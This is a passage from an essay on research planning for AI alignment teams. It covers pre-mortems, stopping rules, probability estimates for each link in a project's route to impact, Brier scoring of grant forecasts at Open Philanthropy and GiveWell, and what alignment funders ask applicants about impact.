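A second, shorter round should start with the announcement that the project *increased* the risk, because in the first round people are explaining why nothing changed and have no reason to think about harm.

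The three researchers know a lot about their method but perhaps very little about how a company decides to release a model, so it makes sense to invite the colleague who plants the flaws, somebody who has worked on a pre-release audit, and a researcher who favours a competing approach. This takes an hour of their time, which is little compared with nine months of work.

### Turning reasons into changes

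Most of the reasons a team gives in such a session will fall into five groups. The table gives one example from each and a change the team could make to its statement.

| Type of reason | What a participant might write | Change to the statement |
|---|---|---|
| The result was wrong | The method noticed that somebody had retrained the model, not that the model had a flaw | Amended link 1: the colleague also retrains the 60 clean models, giving them harmless habits |
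| A simpler method did as well | A small classifier trained on the model's internal signals found just as many flaws | Wider stopping rule: the project also ends if the classifier matches the method in the April 2027 pilot |
| Nobody with power over a system used it | The auditors liked the method, but the company's security staff would not let outside code near an unreleased model | New observable: by 31 December 2027, an engineer at one of the five named developers runs the method on an internal model |
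| The risk took another form | The harmful behaviour arose between cooperating AI agents, and no single model had a flaw | New observable for an assumption: every six months, at least one of the five developers confirms that its audits still look for flaws inside single models |
| The work sped up dangerous capabilities | Engineers used the method to find and strengthen whatever made a model good at hacking | New stopping rule: the team withholds its code if an outside reviewer concludes that it would help developers improve capabilities more than it would help auditors |

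The retraining problem would be easy to miss. Suppose the colleague plants each flaw by training a model further on examples of bad behaviour, and does no further training on the clean models. A method that only detects extra training could then get a perfect score, but it would be useless in a real audit because developers put all their models through several rounds of training.

Adding the classifier to the stopping rule raises the chance of wrongly ending the project, and the team can calculate by how much. Under the original rule, the project ends if the method finds no more flaws than a set of questions does in 20 flawed pilot models. The new rule also ends it if the method finds no more than the classifier does. The figures below assume that the classifier is as good as the questions and that all successes are independent. If all three find 60% of flaws, the new rule ends the project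 73% of the time, up from 56%. If the method finds 80% of flaws and each rival finds 55%, the chance of wrongly ending the project rises from 6% to 10%. That increase seems acceptable if developers would consider using such a classifier.

Harm is harder to turn into a rule, because the same code may help both auditors and the engineers who build stronger models. AI Safety Camp names progress in AI capabilities as an example of the downsides that applicants should consider, but leaves applicants to weigh them. *The Power of Pre-mortems*, ShadowBox Training's page for Klein's course, describes a variant of the pre-mortem that may help, because it balances the risks of a plan against those of inaction. The course also covers a technique for ranking failure modes, which a team that has listed 30 reasons for failure will need.

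A stopping rule is the change a pre-mortem is least likely to produce unless the team asks for one. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, quoted in Adam Smith, Esq.'s *The Premortem* (2017), guessed that a pre-mortem on a plan that is about to go ahead will generally improve the plan but not get it abandoned. Koller and Lovallo, writing about business decisions, intend this. They hold the exercise after the decision to proceed, and say that people's incentives change because it is not meant to alter that decision. They have a point, since a junior researcher may well say less if an honest answer could lead to three colleagues losing their jobs. The team can leave the decision to start undiscussed and still end the session by asking what they would see by April if the failure they imagined were already under way. The answers are candidates for a stopping rule.

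### How sessions go wrong

Some reasons for failure apply to every project, so giving them doesn't commit anyone to a specific claim. McDermott advises leaders to push people beyond answers such as "budget, time, or management". In alignment research, the equivalents might be that developers didn't care or that AI progressed too fast. The leader can ask which developer didn't use the work, who there made that decision, and what they used instead.

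People also tend to blame outside causes when they imagine failing. *Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, 2021) reports a pilot and three preregistered studies with 2,345 participants in all, who predicted basketball or fantasy football results, set themselves health goals or solved anagrams. Those who imagined failing put more of the blame on things outside their control, such as luck or the weather, especially when compared with people who imagined succeeding, and they were no more likely to do anything to improve their results. Participants worked alone on short tasks, so a research team might behave differently. And for the later links of a route to impact, outside causes are often the right answer, because a developer can ignore a good method. But a team that stops there hasn't considered what it can do itself. McDermott's version of the exercise has a second round of writing, in which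 everyone takes two minutes to answer the question "What can I do to reduce chance of a fiasco?"

Advice differs on the leader's role in the session. Klein has the project manager read first, but only once everyone has finished writing. McKinsey Quarterly's *Bias Busters* describes a technology company where the project leader went first to show that the meeting was about honest disclosure. The biggest problems raised there were organisational, such as getting senior managers to sign off quickly. Koller and Lovallo say that neither the chief executive nor the project's champion should run the session.

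Silent writing stops the leader from influencing what people put on paper, but not what they choose to read aloud. Someone who has written that the leader's favourite assumption is false may read out a milder item if the leader has just done the same. A leader who goes first should therefore read out a serious flaw in their own part of the work. It is probably safer still for an outsider to collect unsigned lists and read them out.

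The most common way to waste a pre-mortem may be to write a good list of reasons the project could fail and then not use it. One remedy is to store the list with the registered statement and note beside each reason what the team changed in response, or why it changed nothing. Reviewers of the finished project can then see whether the team foresaw what went wrong.

### Asking for a pre-mortem on an application form

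AI Safety Camp's proposal template includes questions about what can go wrong and about a backup plan. This falls well short of a pre-mortem, because a single author can answer and the wording lets them assume the project will succeed. The proposal also has to attract recruits, which gives the author a reason to choose harmless weaknesses. Grant applicants have an even stronger reason to do so.

A funder could easily change "can" to "did" in its question. It could state on the form that the grant ended two years ago, the work was well received and the risk is unchanged, then ask the applicant to explain why. Applicants would find it harder to give a safe answer to a follow-up question about what they changed in the plan as a result. The camp already asks applicants to open their drafts to comments from its trusted advisors, who could add other reasons for the failure.

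### Evidence that pre-mortems help

Klein's article cites one experiment, which Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington published in 1989. He writes that imagining an event as having already happened "increases the ability to correctly identify reasons for future outcomes by 30%". Collins corrects this in *The premortem*, explaining that people who imagined that the event had certainly happened gave about 30% more reasons than people who imagined that it might, but the researchers did not assess whether the reasons were any good. The experiment therefore does not support the word "correctly", since the additional reasons could be bad guesses.

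Gallop's *How to Catch a Black Swan* compared the quality of results from pre-mortems and brainstorming. As Collins describes the study, 101 experienced programme managers and engineers worked in random teams of four to six. Each team learned one of the techniques and had 45 minutes to find risks in a plan to add a proximity fuse to a torpedo. A panel of senior academics scored the results blind. The pre-mortem teams found more risks that were both creative and plausible, and proposed more effective changes to the plan. They were also better at naming the hard-to-predict risks that people had missed in the real case the scenario was based on. This last result is the closest thing to evidence that the method finds *true* reasons, but it comes from only about 20 teams and one scenario.

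A team that identifies a risk may still fail to avoid it. *Premortem light* (2016) reports an experiment that measured how teams performed after planning. Forty-eight officer cadets tackled six field challenges in small teams, using a short pre-mortem for half of the challenges and their usual way of checking plans for the other half. With the pre-mortem, they made better plans, got stuck on one approach less often and made fewer errors, without taking longer overall. However, success in these challenges didn't depend on an outside organisation adopting the result, as an alignment project's impact may.

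Practitioners' reports are favourable, but they are weak evidence. Miller, who led an outside team that reviewed military concepts for the Pentagon from 2002 to 2007, says the team learned something new from every one of a couple of dozen reviews, but an hour of any kind of serious criticism might have had the same result.

None of these experiments followed a project for months, and none involved alignment researchers, so nobody knows whether pre-mortems make alignment projects more successful. Even if pre-mortems doubled the share of projects whose route succeeds, from 10% to 20%, a trial would need about 200 projects in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

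The most consistent finding is that pre-mortems make people less confident. Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010), in *Evaluating the effectiveness of the PreMortem technique on plan confidence*, had 178 students assess a plan for a lockdown against H1N1 flu under five conditions. By Collins's account, the pre-mortem reduced confidence about twice as much as listing pros and cons, or cons alone. Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott (2020), in *Premortem*, ran an experiment with 53 people and also found that confidence fell more among students who imagined failure than among those who imagined success or did an unrelated task. In their second experiment, with 43 people, groups and individuals did not differ significantly, but the study was small and could easily have missed a moderate difference. Gandhi's participants became less confident too. Munnich, Ortega and colleagues (2018), in *Reducing the Overconfidence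 Effect and Planning Fallacy*, tested a related technique and failed to replicate an earlier finding that students became less overconfident about an exam after listing reasons why they might do poorly.

Lower confidence is an improvement only if the team was too confident before, and it may not last. When the students in the lockdown experiment went on to suggest solutions, confidence rose most in the pre-mortem group, and an alignment team could likewise be reassured by fixes that nobody has tried. The team can check whether the exercise moved its confidence in the right direction by writing down a probability for each link before and after the session and later comparing both sets with what happened.

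## Putting probabilities on the links and scoring them

Two teams could file the same statement with very different expectations. One might be almost certain that a developer will use its method in an audit, while the other might put the chance at one in twenty and think the project worth trying anyway. If no developer uses either method, the first team was probably overconfident and the second may have judged the odds well, but a reviewer can only tell the difference if both teams wrote down a probability.

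Words such as "likely" are too vague to score well. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, tried to learn from past forecasts of events at least ten years away. Many forecasters gave no degree of confidence, and others used terms like "possibly", which can mean widely different probabilities. Scoring depends on the stated probability because having half of one's predictions come true is a good record if they were made at 50% but a bad one if they were made at 90%.

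### Conditional probabilities

The probability for each link should be the chance that it holds if every earlier link has held. Suppose the team in the invented project gives its four links 60%, 50%, 30% and 20%. The probability that all four hold is 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.018, or 1.8%.

| Link | Probability if all earlier links held | Probability that the route gets this far | What happened | Squared error |
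|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Passes its test | 60% | 60% | Held | 0.16 |
| 2. Beats the baseline | 50% | 30% | Failed | 0.25 |
| 3. A developer uses it | 30% | 9% | Void | None |
| 4. Changes a decision | 20% | 1.8% | Void | None |

The team can partly calculate the first two probabilities. If it knew that the method finds 80% of planted flaws and the baseline questions find 55%, the first link would hold about 87% of the time. When it did, the second would hold a little over 80% of the time, ignoring the limit on false alarms. The team's figures are lower because it doesn't know that its method is that good.

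Links that depend on the same circumstances can be multiplied safely as long as each probability assumes that the earlier links succeeded. This condition is easy to forget when estimating the later links. Suppose developers in 2028 are equally likely to take audits seriously or to treat them as a formality. If they take audits seriously, there is a 50% chance that one of them uses the method (the third link), and then a 24% chance that it changes a decision (the fourth). If audits are a formality, the chances are 10% and zero. Averaging across the two cases gives 30% for the third link and 12% for the fourth. But 12% is the wrong number to multiply by, because a developer that has adopted the method probably takes audits seriously. The probability of that is 0.25/0.30, or 83%, so the fourth link should be 83% of 24%, or 20%. Using 12% would give a product of 1.1% for the whole chain, which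 is too low.

The fourth link will go untested if the audited model has no hidden flaw, so the team has to say whether its 20% covers this case. It might think that 40% of audited models have such a flaw and that the method would change the decision for half of those. Then 20% is the right number for the chain, and a model with no hidden flaw counts against the forecast, even though it is not evidence against the method. If the team would rather leave the link unscored when there is no hidden flaw, it should write 50% for that link and list the 40% as a separate one.

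### What a probability of 1.8% means

The product is the probability that this exact chain holds, which is lower than the probability that the project does some good. For example, a developer might use the method even though it failed to beat the baseline, perhaps because the auditors find it convenient. If this has a 5% chance of happening whenever one of the first two links fails, and the method then has the same 20% chance of changing a decision, the total probability of doing some good rises to 2.5%.

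The project may also have several routes. With three independent routes at 1.8% each, the chance that at least one works is 5.3%. All three might require the method to pass its test and beat the baseline, but sharing those two links only lowers the chance to 5.1%. It would fall much further if the routes also shared a late and improbable link, such as the same developer's cooperation. If all three always succeed or fail together, the chance stays at 1.8%.

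Small errors in the same direction have a large effect on the product. Adding ten percentage points to each link's probability raises the product to 5.0%, and subtracting ten lowers it to 0.4%. A funder therefore shouldn't prefer a project with a 3% route to one with a 2% route based on these numbers alone.

The number of links can also distort the estimate. Suppose the team splits the third link into approval by the security staff, time in the audit schedule and the audit itself. The three new probabilities must still multiply to the original 30%, so they should average about 67%. If a cautious team gives each of them 50%, the product is 12.5%, and the project looks less than half as promising only because the team described it in more detail.

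Whether 1.8% is too low depends on how much good the changed decision would do and what else the money could buy. A funder that supports 50 independent projects like this one has a 60% chance that at least one of them changes a release decision, even though any particular project will probably fail.

The separate probabilities are more useful than their product because they show where the route is weak. Raising the first link from 60% to 70% would bring the product to 2.1%, while raising the fourth from 20% to 30% would bring it to 2.7%. The team might therefore gain more by spending a month finding out what would persuade an executive to delay a release than by spending it improving the method.

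### Scoring the forecasts

The *Brier score* is the mean squared gap between the stated probabilities and what happened:

Brier score = (1/n) × Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

Here n is the number of forecasts, pᵢ is the probability given to event i, and yᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, someone who always says 50% scores 0.25, and someone who is always certain and always wrong scores 1.

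Suppose the invented method passes its test but doesn't beat the baseline. The squared errors are (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16 and (0.5 − 0)² = 0.25, so the mean is 0.205. The team's last two forecasts were conditional on the second link holding, so they don't count toward the score.

Forecasters get the best expected score by stating what they believe. If the team believes the first link has a 60% chance but writes 90% to impress a funder, its expected score on that link worsens from 0.24 to 0.33.

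The team can use the same calculation to check whether its pre-mortem improved the forecast. If its probabilities before the session were 70% and 65%, they would have scored 0.256. Lowering them after the session made the forecast worse on the first link and better on the second. The score improved overall, but with only two outcomes, that could easily be luck.

A team can also improve its score without knowing anything useful, by adding an easy forecast. If the invented team adds a forecast that the whole chain has a 1.8% chance of succeeding, and the chain fails, that forecast contributes an error of 0.0003 and the team's mean error drops from 0.205 to 0.137. A reviewer should therefore compare scores only on the same set of questions, for example by asking an outsider to forecast the same links.

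A forecaster's score depends on calibration and resolution. *Calibration* is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. *Resolution* is how well the forecaster separates events that will happen from events that won't. If developers adopt 30% of new audit methods, a forecaster who says 30% for every method is perfectly calibrated but has no resolution, and the forecasts wouldn't help a funder choose between two methods.

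Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research, describes how to split the Brier score into three parts:

Brier score = miscalibration − resolution + uncertainty

To calculate miscalibration and resolution, an evaluator groups the forecasts by stated probability and finds the share of events in each group that came true. Miscalibration is the mean squared gap between the stated probabilities and these shares. Resolution is the mean squared gap between these shares and b, the share of all events that came true. Uncertainty is b(1 − b), which is 0.25 if half the events come true.

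A single project produces far too few forecasts for this analysis. If events that a forecaster calls 80% likely happen 60% of the time, it takes roughly 35 to 40 scored forecasts at that level to have an 80% chance of detecting the overconfidence. The invented project would produce about two scored forecasts on average, since the later ones are often void. Even a funder with 100 such projects would score the fourth link only about nine times. One remedy is to add forecasts that can't become void, such as the probability that in 2028 at least one of the five named developers lets outside auditors look inside its models.

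### Open Philanthropy's grant forecasts

The most relevant data come from Open Philanthropy, whose staff began recording numerical forecasts about grants in early 2016, according to its note *Internal Forecasts*. Prieto (2022) analysed the results up to March 2022 in *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?*

An Open Philanthropy staff member who recommends a grant writes an internal case for it, with an optional table for predictions. Each row has a probability, an event and preferably an exact date. Typical entries gave a 70% chance that a grantee would have staff in at least two European countries besides the UK by January 2018, and an 80% chance that Open Philanthropy would want to renew a grant. Write-ups had three to eight predictions each. Once the grant is approved, the predictions go into a database. The same staff member later marks each one true, false or "not assessed", usually while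 considering a renewal, and can see a chart of their calibration.

By March 2022, staff had made 2,850 predictions and scored 743 of them as true or false. The table gives Open Philanthropy's counts and the share that came true, calculated from those counts.

| Stated probability | Scored forecasts | Came true | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10% | 44 | 5 | 11% |
| 10–20% | 42 | 10 | 24% |
| 20–30% | 73 | 20 | 27% |
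| 30–40% | 60 | 24 | 40% |
| 40–50% | 151 | 69 | 46% |
| 50–60% | 100 | 64 | 64% |
| 60–70% | 130 | 86 | 66% |
| 70–80% | 94 | 65 | 69% |
| 80–90% | 41 | 34 | 83% |
| 90–100% | 8 | 5 | 63% |

Prieto concluded that staff were reasonably well calibrated, except that events they considered more than 90% likely happened only slightly more than half the time. That group contains just eight forecasts, but his method gives a 90% interval of about 34% to 83% for its true rate, so bad luck doesn't explain the result very well. A commenter on Open Philanthropy's forum post about the study thought Prieto's conclusion was too generous, because the groups with the highest and lowest probabilities both lean towards overconfidence. In reply, Prieto fitted a line to the calibration curve and found a 95% confidence interval of 0.77 to 1.00 for its slope, where perfect calibration gives 1. He considered this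 stronger evidence of general overconfidence than his earlier checks.

The overall Brier score was 0.217, compared with 0.25 for always saying 50%. In *How accurate are Open Phil's predictions?* (2022), slides for a workshop that June, Prieto splits this into 0.004 for miscalibration, minus 0.037 for resolution, plus 0.250 for uncertainty. The best possible resolution would have been about 0.25, so although the probabilities staff gave roughly matched how often the predicted events happened, staff were not very good at telling which grants would reach their milestones. They made most forecasts in seconds or minutes. Luke Muehlhauser suggests that this is because reflection and training may be enough for good calibration, while good resolution takes research into the particular case. The slides show no sign that accuracy improved over the years.

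Accuracy did not clearly fall for events further in the future, but only 13% of the predictions looked four or more years ahead, and staff chose what to predict, so they may have made long-range forecasts only about things that seemed predictable. Open Philanthropy cites some support for this from other forecasting projects. Accuracy fell as the time to the outcome grew in the Good Judgment Project, where organisers set the questions, but rose on PredictionBook, where users pick their own.

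Prieto adds three caveats. Forecasters usually scored their own predictions, so they could have chosen easy events or read ambiguous outcomes in their own favour without noticing. Another 487 predictions were overdue for scoring, mostly because they concerned active grants that might be renewed, and these are unlikely to be a random sample. He also formed all his hypotheses after looking at the data. In the slides, he says he is "very scared" of Goodhart's law, by which a measure stops being reliable once people aim at it.

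Staff marked 115 more predictions as "not assessed". Some were too vague or too much work to check, and others depended on a condition that was never met, like the void links in the invented project. Another 57 had no end date.

According to the forum discussion, only 2% of the predictions were about something bad happening, which is too few to test for optimism. An alignment team that has run a pre-mortem already has a list of bad outcomes and could attach a probability to each of the most serious ones. One commenter suggested having a colleague choose the questions after reading the write-up, so that forecasters can't avoid the hard or important ones. Prieto replied that Open Philanthropy was trying this, but that outsiders need a lot of context, much of it confidential, and that staff who have that context are short of time.

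Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, says its grantmakers still often make such predictions, although it closed its separate forecasting fund in March 2026. It does not seem to have published newer accuracy figures.

### Good forecasts and good grants

GiveWell, which directs donations mostly to health programmes in poor countries, compares its forecasts with what happened and estimates how much good the grants did. This makes it possible to see whether its forecasts were more accurate for the grants that did more good.

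GiveWell's *Making Predictions about Our Grants* (2024) reviews 198 resolved forecasts out of 660 made between 2021 and 2023. As at Open Philanthropy, events that staff thought unlikely happened somewhat more often than expected, and likely ones somewhat less often. Some forecasts came due before GiveWell had done the analysis needed to resolve them. Staff also found that they and their grantees were often too optimistic about timelines. An alignment team that expects a developer to adopt its method within 18 months should probably worry about the same error.

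The forecasts for one grant look worse. GiveWell (2025) lists 21 forecasts about New Incentives, a charity that pays small sums to caregivers in northern Nigeria who have their children vaccinated, and counts eight as accurate. This count is a crude measure, since an event with a 30% chance should happen three times in ten, but the Brier score calculated from the list is also poor. At about 0.298, it is worse than the score from always saying 50%, whereas correct probabilities would have given an expected score of about 0.20. Several forecasts overlap, such as two about the size of the same grant, so a single surprise could count twice.

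Yet the programme did much better than GiveWell had expected. GiveWell now estimates that its first $17 million grant averted or will avert about 7,900 deaths, compared with 4,300 under its original assumptions, mainly because enrolling a child cost about $18 instead of $38. None of the 21 forecasts was about this cost, and GiveWell says it also failed to make explicit predictions about enrolment. The forecasts covered things like vaccine stocks and the size of later grants, which were easier to ask about but mattered less. Prieto says in his slides that an event's probability has nothing to do with its importance, so good foresight does not guarantee good decisions.

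The opposite happened with a grant to Helen Keller Intl for vitamin A supplements in Nigeria. GiveWell estimates that the charity delivered about 11 million supplements in the first two years, as expected. But GiveWell's *What We've Learned from Our First Lookbacks* (2025) estimates that the grant averted around 450 deaths, down from a projected 2,200. Vitamin A deficiency was probably rarer than GiveWell had assumed, and about 45% of the children would have received supplements anyway, not the 5% GiveWell had originally guessed. GiveWell had registered no forecasts for this grant, but forecasts about deliveries alone would have scored well.

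A $65 million grant for chlorine dispensers in Kenya, Uganda and Malawi failed at a similar point. GiveWell's *Lookback* on the grant reports that the charity installed about 24,000 new dispensers, as projected. Independent surveys later suggested that the dispensers had only about a third as many users as GiveWell had estimated, and GiveWell decided not to renew the funding (GiveWell, *Looking Back to Give Better*).

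All these impact figures are GiveWell's own estimates, and it reviewed large or important grants first. Still, in both disappointing cases the grantee did what it had promised, and the shortfall came later in the chain. The same could happen to the invented project if a developer ran the method in every audit but other tests were already catching the same flaws. A forecast of that overlap would be more useful than another forecast of whether the paper will appear on time.

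### Predicting the results of research

The first two links of the invented project are predictions about an experiment, and researchers have begun to measure how well people and language models make such predictions. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, collected pairs of competing ideas from AI conference papers, such as two methods for getting a model to ignore its safety training. The task was to say, from descriptions alone, which idea had done better on most of the paper's benchmarks.

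Wen and colleagues recruited 25 researchers to judge 45 pairs about language processing. Most had published on the topic they were judging. Five people judged each pair, and the majority vote was right 48.9% of the time, about the same as guessing. Counting only the best researcher on each topic, chosen after the fact, raised this to 60%. A version of GPT-4.1 trained on 6,000 earlier pairs and connected to a search tool for papers was right 64.4% of the time. It beat the majority vote by only seven pairs, so chance could explain the gap, but the experts' result gives any team that feels sure its method will win a reason for doubt.

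The system did better on the full set of 1,585 pairs, with 77% accuracy, and got 63.6% on unpublished ideas that it could not have seen in training. Models without the special training did no better than guessing, but the scoring was strict, because a model got no credit if it changed its answer when the two ideas swapped places.

Later work suggests that experience with similar experiments helps models predict results. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) reports that smaller models trained on past comparisons matched or beat leading general models. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026) draws on more than 2,600 experimental records from nine research settings. Giving models knowledge from earlier experiments in the same setting raised the rank correlation between predicted and actual results by 0.27, and could help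 more than switching to another model.

An alignment team could use such a system as the outside forecaster for its first two links and record the system's forecasts alongside its own. But these studies mostly concern predicting which of two ideas wins, and the team also needs the probability of a lead of 12 flawed models.

No comparable training data exist for the last two links. Thousands of papers report which method scored higher on a benchmark, usually within months of the work, but companies seldom disclose why they delayed or restricted a model. Nobody can check the route's final claim, about severe harm, so no forecast of the project's effect on risk can get a Brier score. A team with an excellent record on experiments may therefore be no better than anyone else at predicting whether its work will make AI safer.

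## The theory-of-change section of a grant application

The simplest place for a team to keep a statement with dates and probabilities is its grant application, because most teams have to write one anyway and the funder keeps a dated copy that the team can't change. How well this works depends on what the funder asks for and whether anybody rereads the answer after the last payment.

### What alignment funders ask for

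The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, asks most explicitly for a route to impact. In 2025 it launched the Alignment Project, a fund it runs with a coalition of governments, companies and charities. AISI's *How to apply* lists five criteria for proposals. One of them, that a proposal be "actionable", requires applicants to outline "pathways for impact", including how they will share their findings or put them into practice. *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) says applications must pass all five criteria, so in principle excellent science can't make up for a missing route to impact.

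The first stage of the application has no separate field for the route to impact, although the criteria might lead applicants to expect one. AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* allows up to 500 words for the problem and the proposed solution, 500 for deliverables and a timeline, and 200 for the budget. Shortlisted applicants then spend about four weeks improving the proposal with a research sponsor, an expert who doesn't sit on the panel that assesses the final version.

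AISI also runs the Challenge Fund, which offers £50,000 to £200,000 per project. AISI's *Grants* asks for "clear pathways to impact" and for research that would not happen without the money. The second request is useful because a grant achieves little if someone else would have funded the work.

In its 2026 call for research on trustworthy AI, the philanthropic organisation Schmidt Sciences says it will consider whether there is a plausible case that the work will meaningfully reduce risks from frontier AI, meaning the most capable systems. It also lists common weaknesses of unsuccessful proposals, including failing to state clearly what would happen if the project succeeded and what people would learn if it failed. A team that has already written down its links and its stopping result can answer both questions.

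Other funders are less strict about the route. The AI Risk Mitigation Fund's *Our grantmaking process* states that the fund prefers applicants with a clear theory of change but will still support a project with a vaguer or less direct case if it looks good enough. One fund manager assesses the application and scores it from −5 to +5, and other managers add their own scores. The fund approves the grant if the average passes a threshold, probably between 2.5 and 3. A vague route can therefore lower an application's score without ruling out a grant.

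The fund has a good reason for this flexibility, because some grants are partly experiments. Its team, then working under the Long-Term Future Fund, was the first to pay for Robert Miles's videos explaining AI safety. Other funders doubted that such videos were worthwhile, and the grant was partly meant to find out. A registered statement can include such an aim if it specifies what the funder expects to learn and by when.

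Open Philanthropy explained much of the route to impact itself in its *Request for Proposals* (2025), a call for technical safety research on which it expected to spend about $40 million. The request describes two problems that worry Open Philanthropy: keeping AI agents with roughly human abilities under control, and finding safety techniques that still work on systems far more capable than people. It then lists 21 research areas that Open Philanthropy thinks would help. Applicants began with a 300-word expression of interest, and Open Philanthropy warned that it might later ask them to connect their proposal to its two concerns.

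This means a machine learning researcher doesn't have to invent a story about catastrophe. The hypothetical project on hidden flaws, for example, would fit two of the funder's favourite areas, planting flaws to test alignment methods and finding practical uses for interpretability. Open Philanthropy even points to the project's second link in the call, noting that interpretability methods have seldom beaten methods that don't look inside the model. But an applicant who only picks an area hasn't said how the result would reach a developer. And if the funder's assumptions about that area are wrong, every grant in it may fail for the same reason.

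The AI company Thinking Machines asks for less. Applicants to its *Safety Research Grants*, which had a 2026 deadline of 25 September, send a one-page project summary. The company judges relevance by how directly the proposal addresses important problems in model safety. The Foresight Institute, a non-profit that supports work on emerging technologies, similarly limits its grants to four areas, including security technologies and neurotechnology. Its *Secure AI Grant* does not mention a route to impact. A relevant topic covers only the first step in writing a statement, which is to name the failure.

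Short application forms are not much of an obstacle. The checkable version of the invented project's statement takes about 200 words. It would fit easily into one of AISI's 500-word fields, though in a 300-word expression of interest it would leave only 100 words for the research itself.

### What happens at the end of a grant

AISI also has the most demanding rules for finished projects. It pays Alignment Project grants monthly in arrears, after the team reports on its milestones. At the end, the team submits a report on its findings, deliverables and overall impact, and AISI staff check whether the project achieved all the agreed outcomes. If a team can't complete its project and has no valid reason, the funders may ask for part of the money back.

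However, the final report comes too early to test most routes. AISI recommends four to six months for projects it funds directly, and six to 24 months for the programme in general. The invented project would finish in September 2027, but its last two links aren't due until June and December 2028, so a section on impact written in October 2027 could do little more than repeat the forecast.

On its website, AISI publishes short summaries of individual projects it supports and what they might contribute, rather than the applicants' own statements. The table compares the funders' stated requirements.

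| Funder | Route to impact | Publication of the route | Checks during or after the grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, Alignment Project | Required under one of five criteria | Summaries of funded projects | Milestone reports; staff compare the final report with the agreed outcomes |
| AISI, Challenge Fund | Required | Not mentioned | Milestone reports; progress updates against agreed measures |
| Schmidt Sciences | A plausible argument that the work reduces risk | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
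| AI Risk Mitigation Fund | Preferred | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Open Philanthropy, 2025 | The funder may ask how the project relates to its concerns | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Foresight Institute | Not mentioned | Names of grantees only | Progress updates against milestones; later payments may depend on progress |
| Thinking Machines | Only relevance to model safety | Not mentioned | Scheduled check-ins |

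None of these funders says it will revisit a project's route to impact after the project ends. The first round of the Alignment Project would be a good place to try this. AISI's *The Alignment Project* reports that the fund awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects, all of which had to meet the criterion about pathways for impact. There may not be another such group soon. In February 2026, the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* announced a second round, but AISI now says it is unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026.

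### How good a register an application makes

An application has advantages over a document that a team writes for itself. Someone outside the team has a copy and knows when it arrived. An expert reads it closely and can ask awkward questions, such as whether the applicants have spoken to any of the developers they name. And because money is at stake, people who would never do the exercise voluntarily will set aside a week for it.

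The money also gives applicants a reason to exaggerate. Suppose two equally good teams each have a 10% chance that a developer will use their method. One team writes 10% and the other writes 30%. A funder that believes both will support the second, and if nobody checks later, the second team faces no consequences for its claim. Honest teams may eventually notice this and raise their own numbers.

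A funder can detect the exaggeration only across many grants, because even a project with a true 30% chance of success usually fails. If 60 projects each have a 30% chance, 11 or fewer will succeed only about 3% of the time. If the true chance is 10%, that will happen about 99% of the time. These figures assume that the projects succeed or fail independently, so the evidence would be much weaker if all 60 depended on the same few developers. The funder would also need to have collected the probabilities in a comparable form.

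Applicants have even less reason to be frank about harm. The AI Risk Mitigation Fund tries to reject projects that could substantially speed up AI progress or help a company make a dangerous system look safe, so applicants who mention such a danger may hurt their chances of funding. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues, 2021) makes the same point about public research funders, whose criteria tend to stress benefits and needs.

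It can also be unclear which version of the application counts. The Alignment Project has an expression of interest, a full proposal that applicants revise with their sponsor, and a funding agreement. A route that looked bold in September may be more modest by November, which is often an improvement. A reviewer should use the version the funder agreed to pay for, but the others are worth keeping as a record of what changed.

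The biggest weakness of the theory-of-change section is that applications are usually private, so outsiders can't compare a team's later claims with what it told the funder. The funder can, but the person who recommended the grant may not be eager to discover that it failed. Some funders make their own forecasts about grants, but these are mostly private too.

### Changes a funder could make

The first option is to publish every project's route to impact on the day the funder announces the grant. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *Publication Norms for Responsible AI* (2020) similarly proposes that researchers publish the results they expect, including social and ethical effects, before they start a project. It compares this with preregistration in psychology. The institute hopes this would make researchers think about harm while they can still change their plans.

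To make the idea attractive, it suggests that researchers could list journalists who would be interested in the benefits of their work. This might well increase participation, but it would also reward benefits that make good news stories, which accident prevention rarely does.

Publication has other drawbacks. A statement may name a developer that spoke to the team in confidence, or reveal an idea that a competitor could finish first. Applicants may also make their forecasts vaguer if they know the forecasts will be public. A funder could let teams black out sensitive details, or wait and publish the original statement with the final report. Waiting protects the team's ideas, but outsiders must then trust the funder not to leave out the embarrassing cases.

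The second option is to base the final report on the application. The funder would copy each link, with its date and probability, into a form and ask the team to mark each one as held, failed, untested or not yet due. This takes little effort and makes it harder for the team to write only about what went well. For the invented project, the funder would send the same form again in January 2029, when the last link is due.

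By then the team may have scattered, and nobody will have much reason to fill in a form. So the third option is to hold back part of the grant until the team delivers the review. The condition for payment matters. Suppose the funder holds back £10,000 of a £200,000 grant and pays it only if a developer has used the method. The invented team gave itself a 9% chance of getting that far, so the payment is worth £900 to it on average. If the team replaces this link with an easier one, such as presenting the method to a developer, and has a 90% chance of success, the payment is worth £9,000. Paying on the outcome therefore rewards teams for writing less ambitious statements, and gives them a reason to lobby developers for a token use of the method.

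If the funder pays for the review itself, the team receives £10,000 whether the links held or failed, as long as it reports on all of them and supplies the evidence. The team therefore no longer earns anything by softening the statement. It may still slant its answers because it wants its next grant, so the funder should have somebody outside the team check a few of them.

A small organisation may not be able to wait two years for £10,000, and a university may have closed the project's account by then. In those cases, the funder could pay the whole grant on time and hire an outside reviewer. That would cost more, but the review would depend less on the team's cooperation.

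### Pathways to Impact

Until 2020, the UK's research councils required impact statements on a much larger scale. Applicants had to describe, in a section called Pathways to Impact, who might benefit from the research and what they would do to make that more likely.

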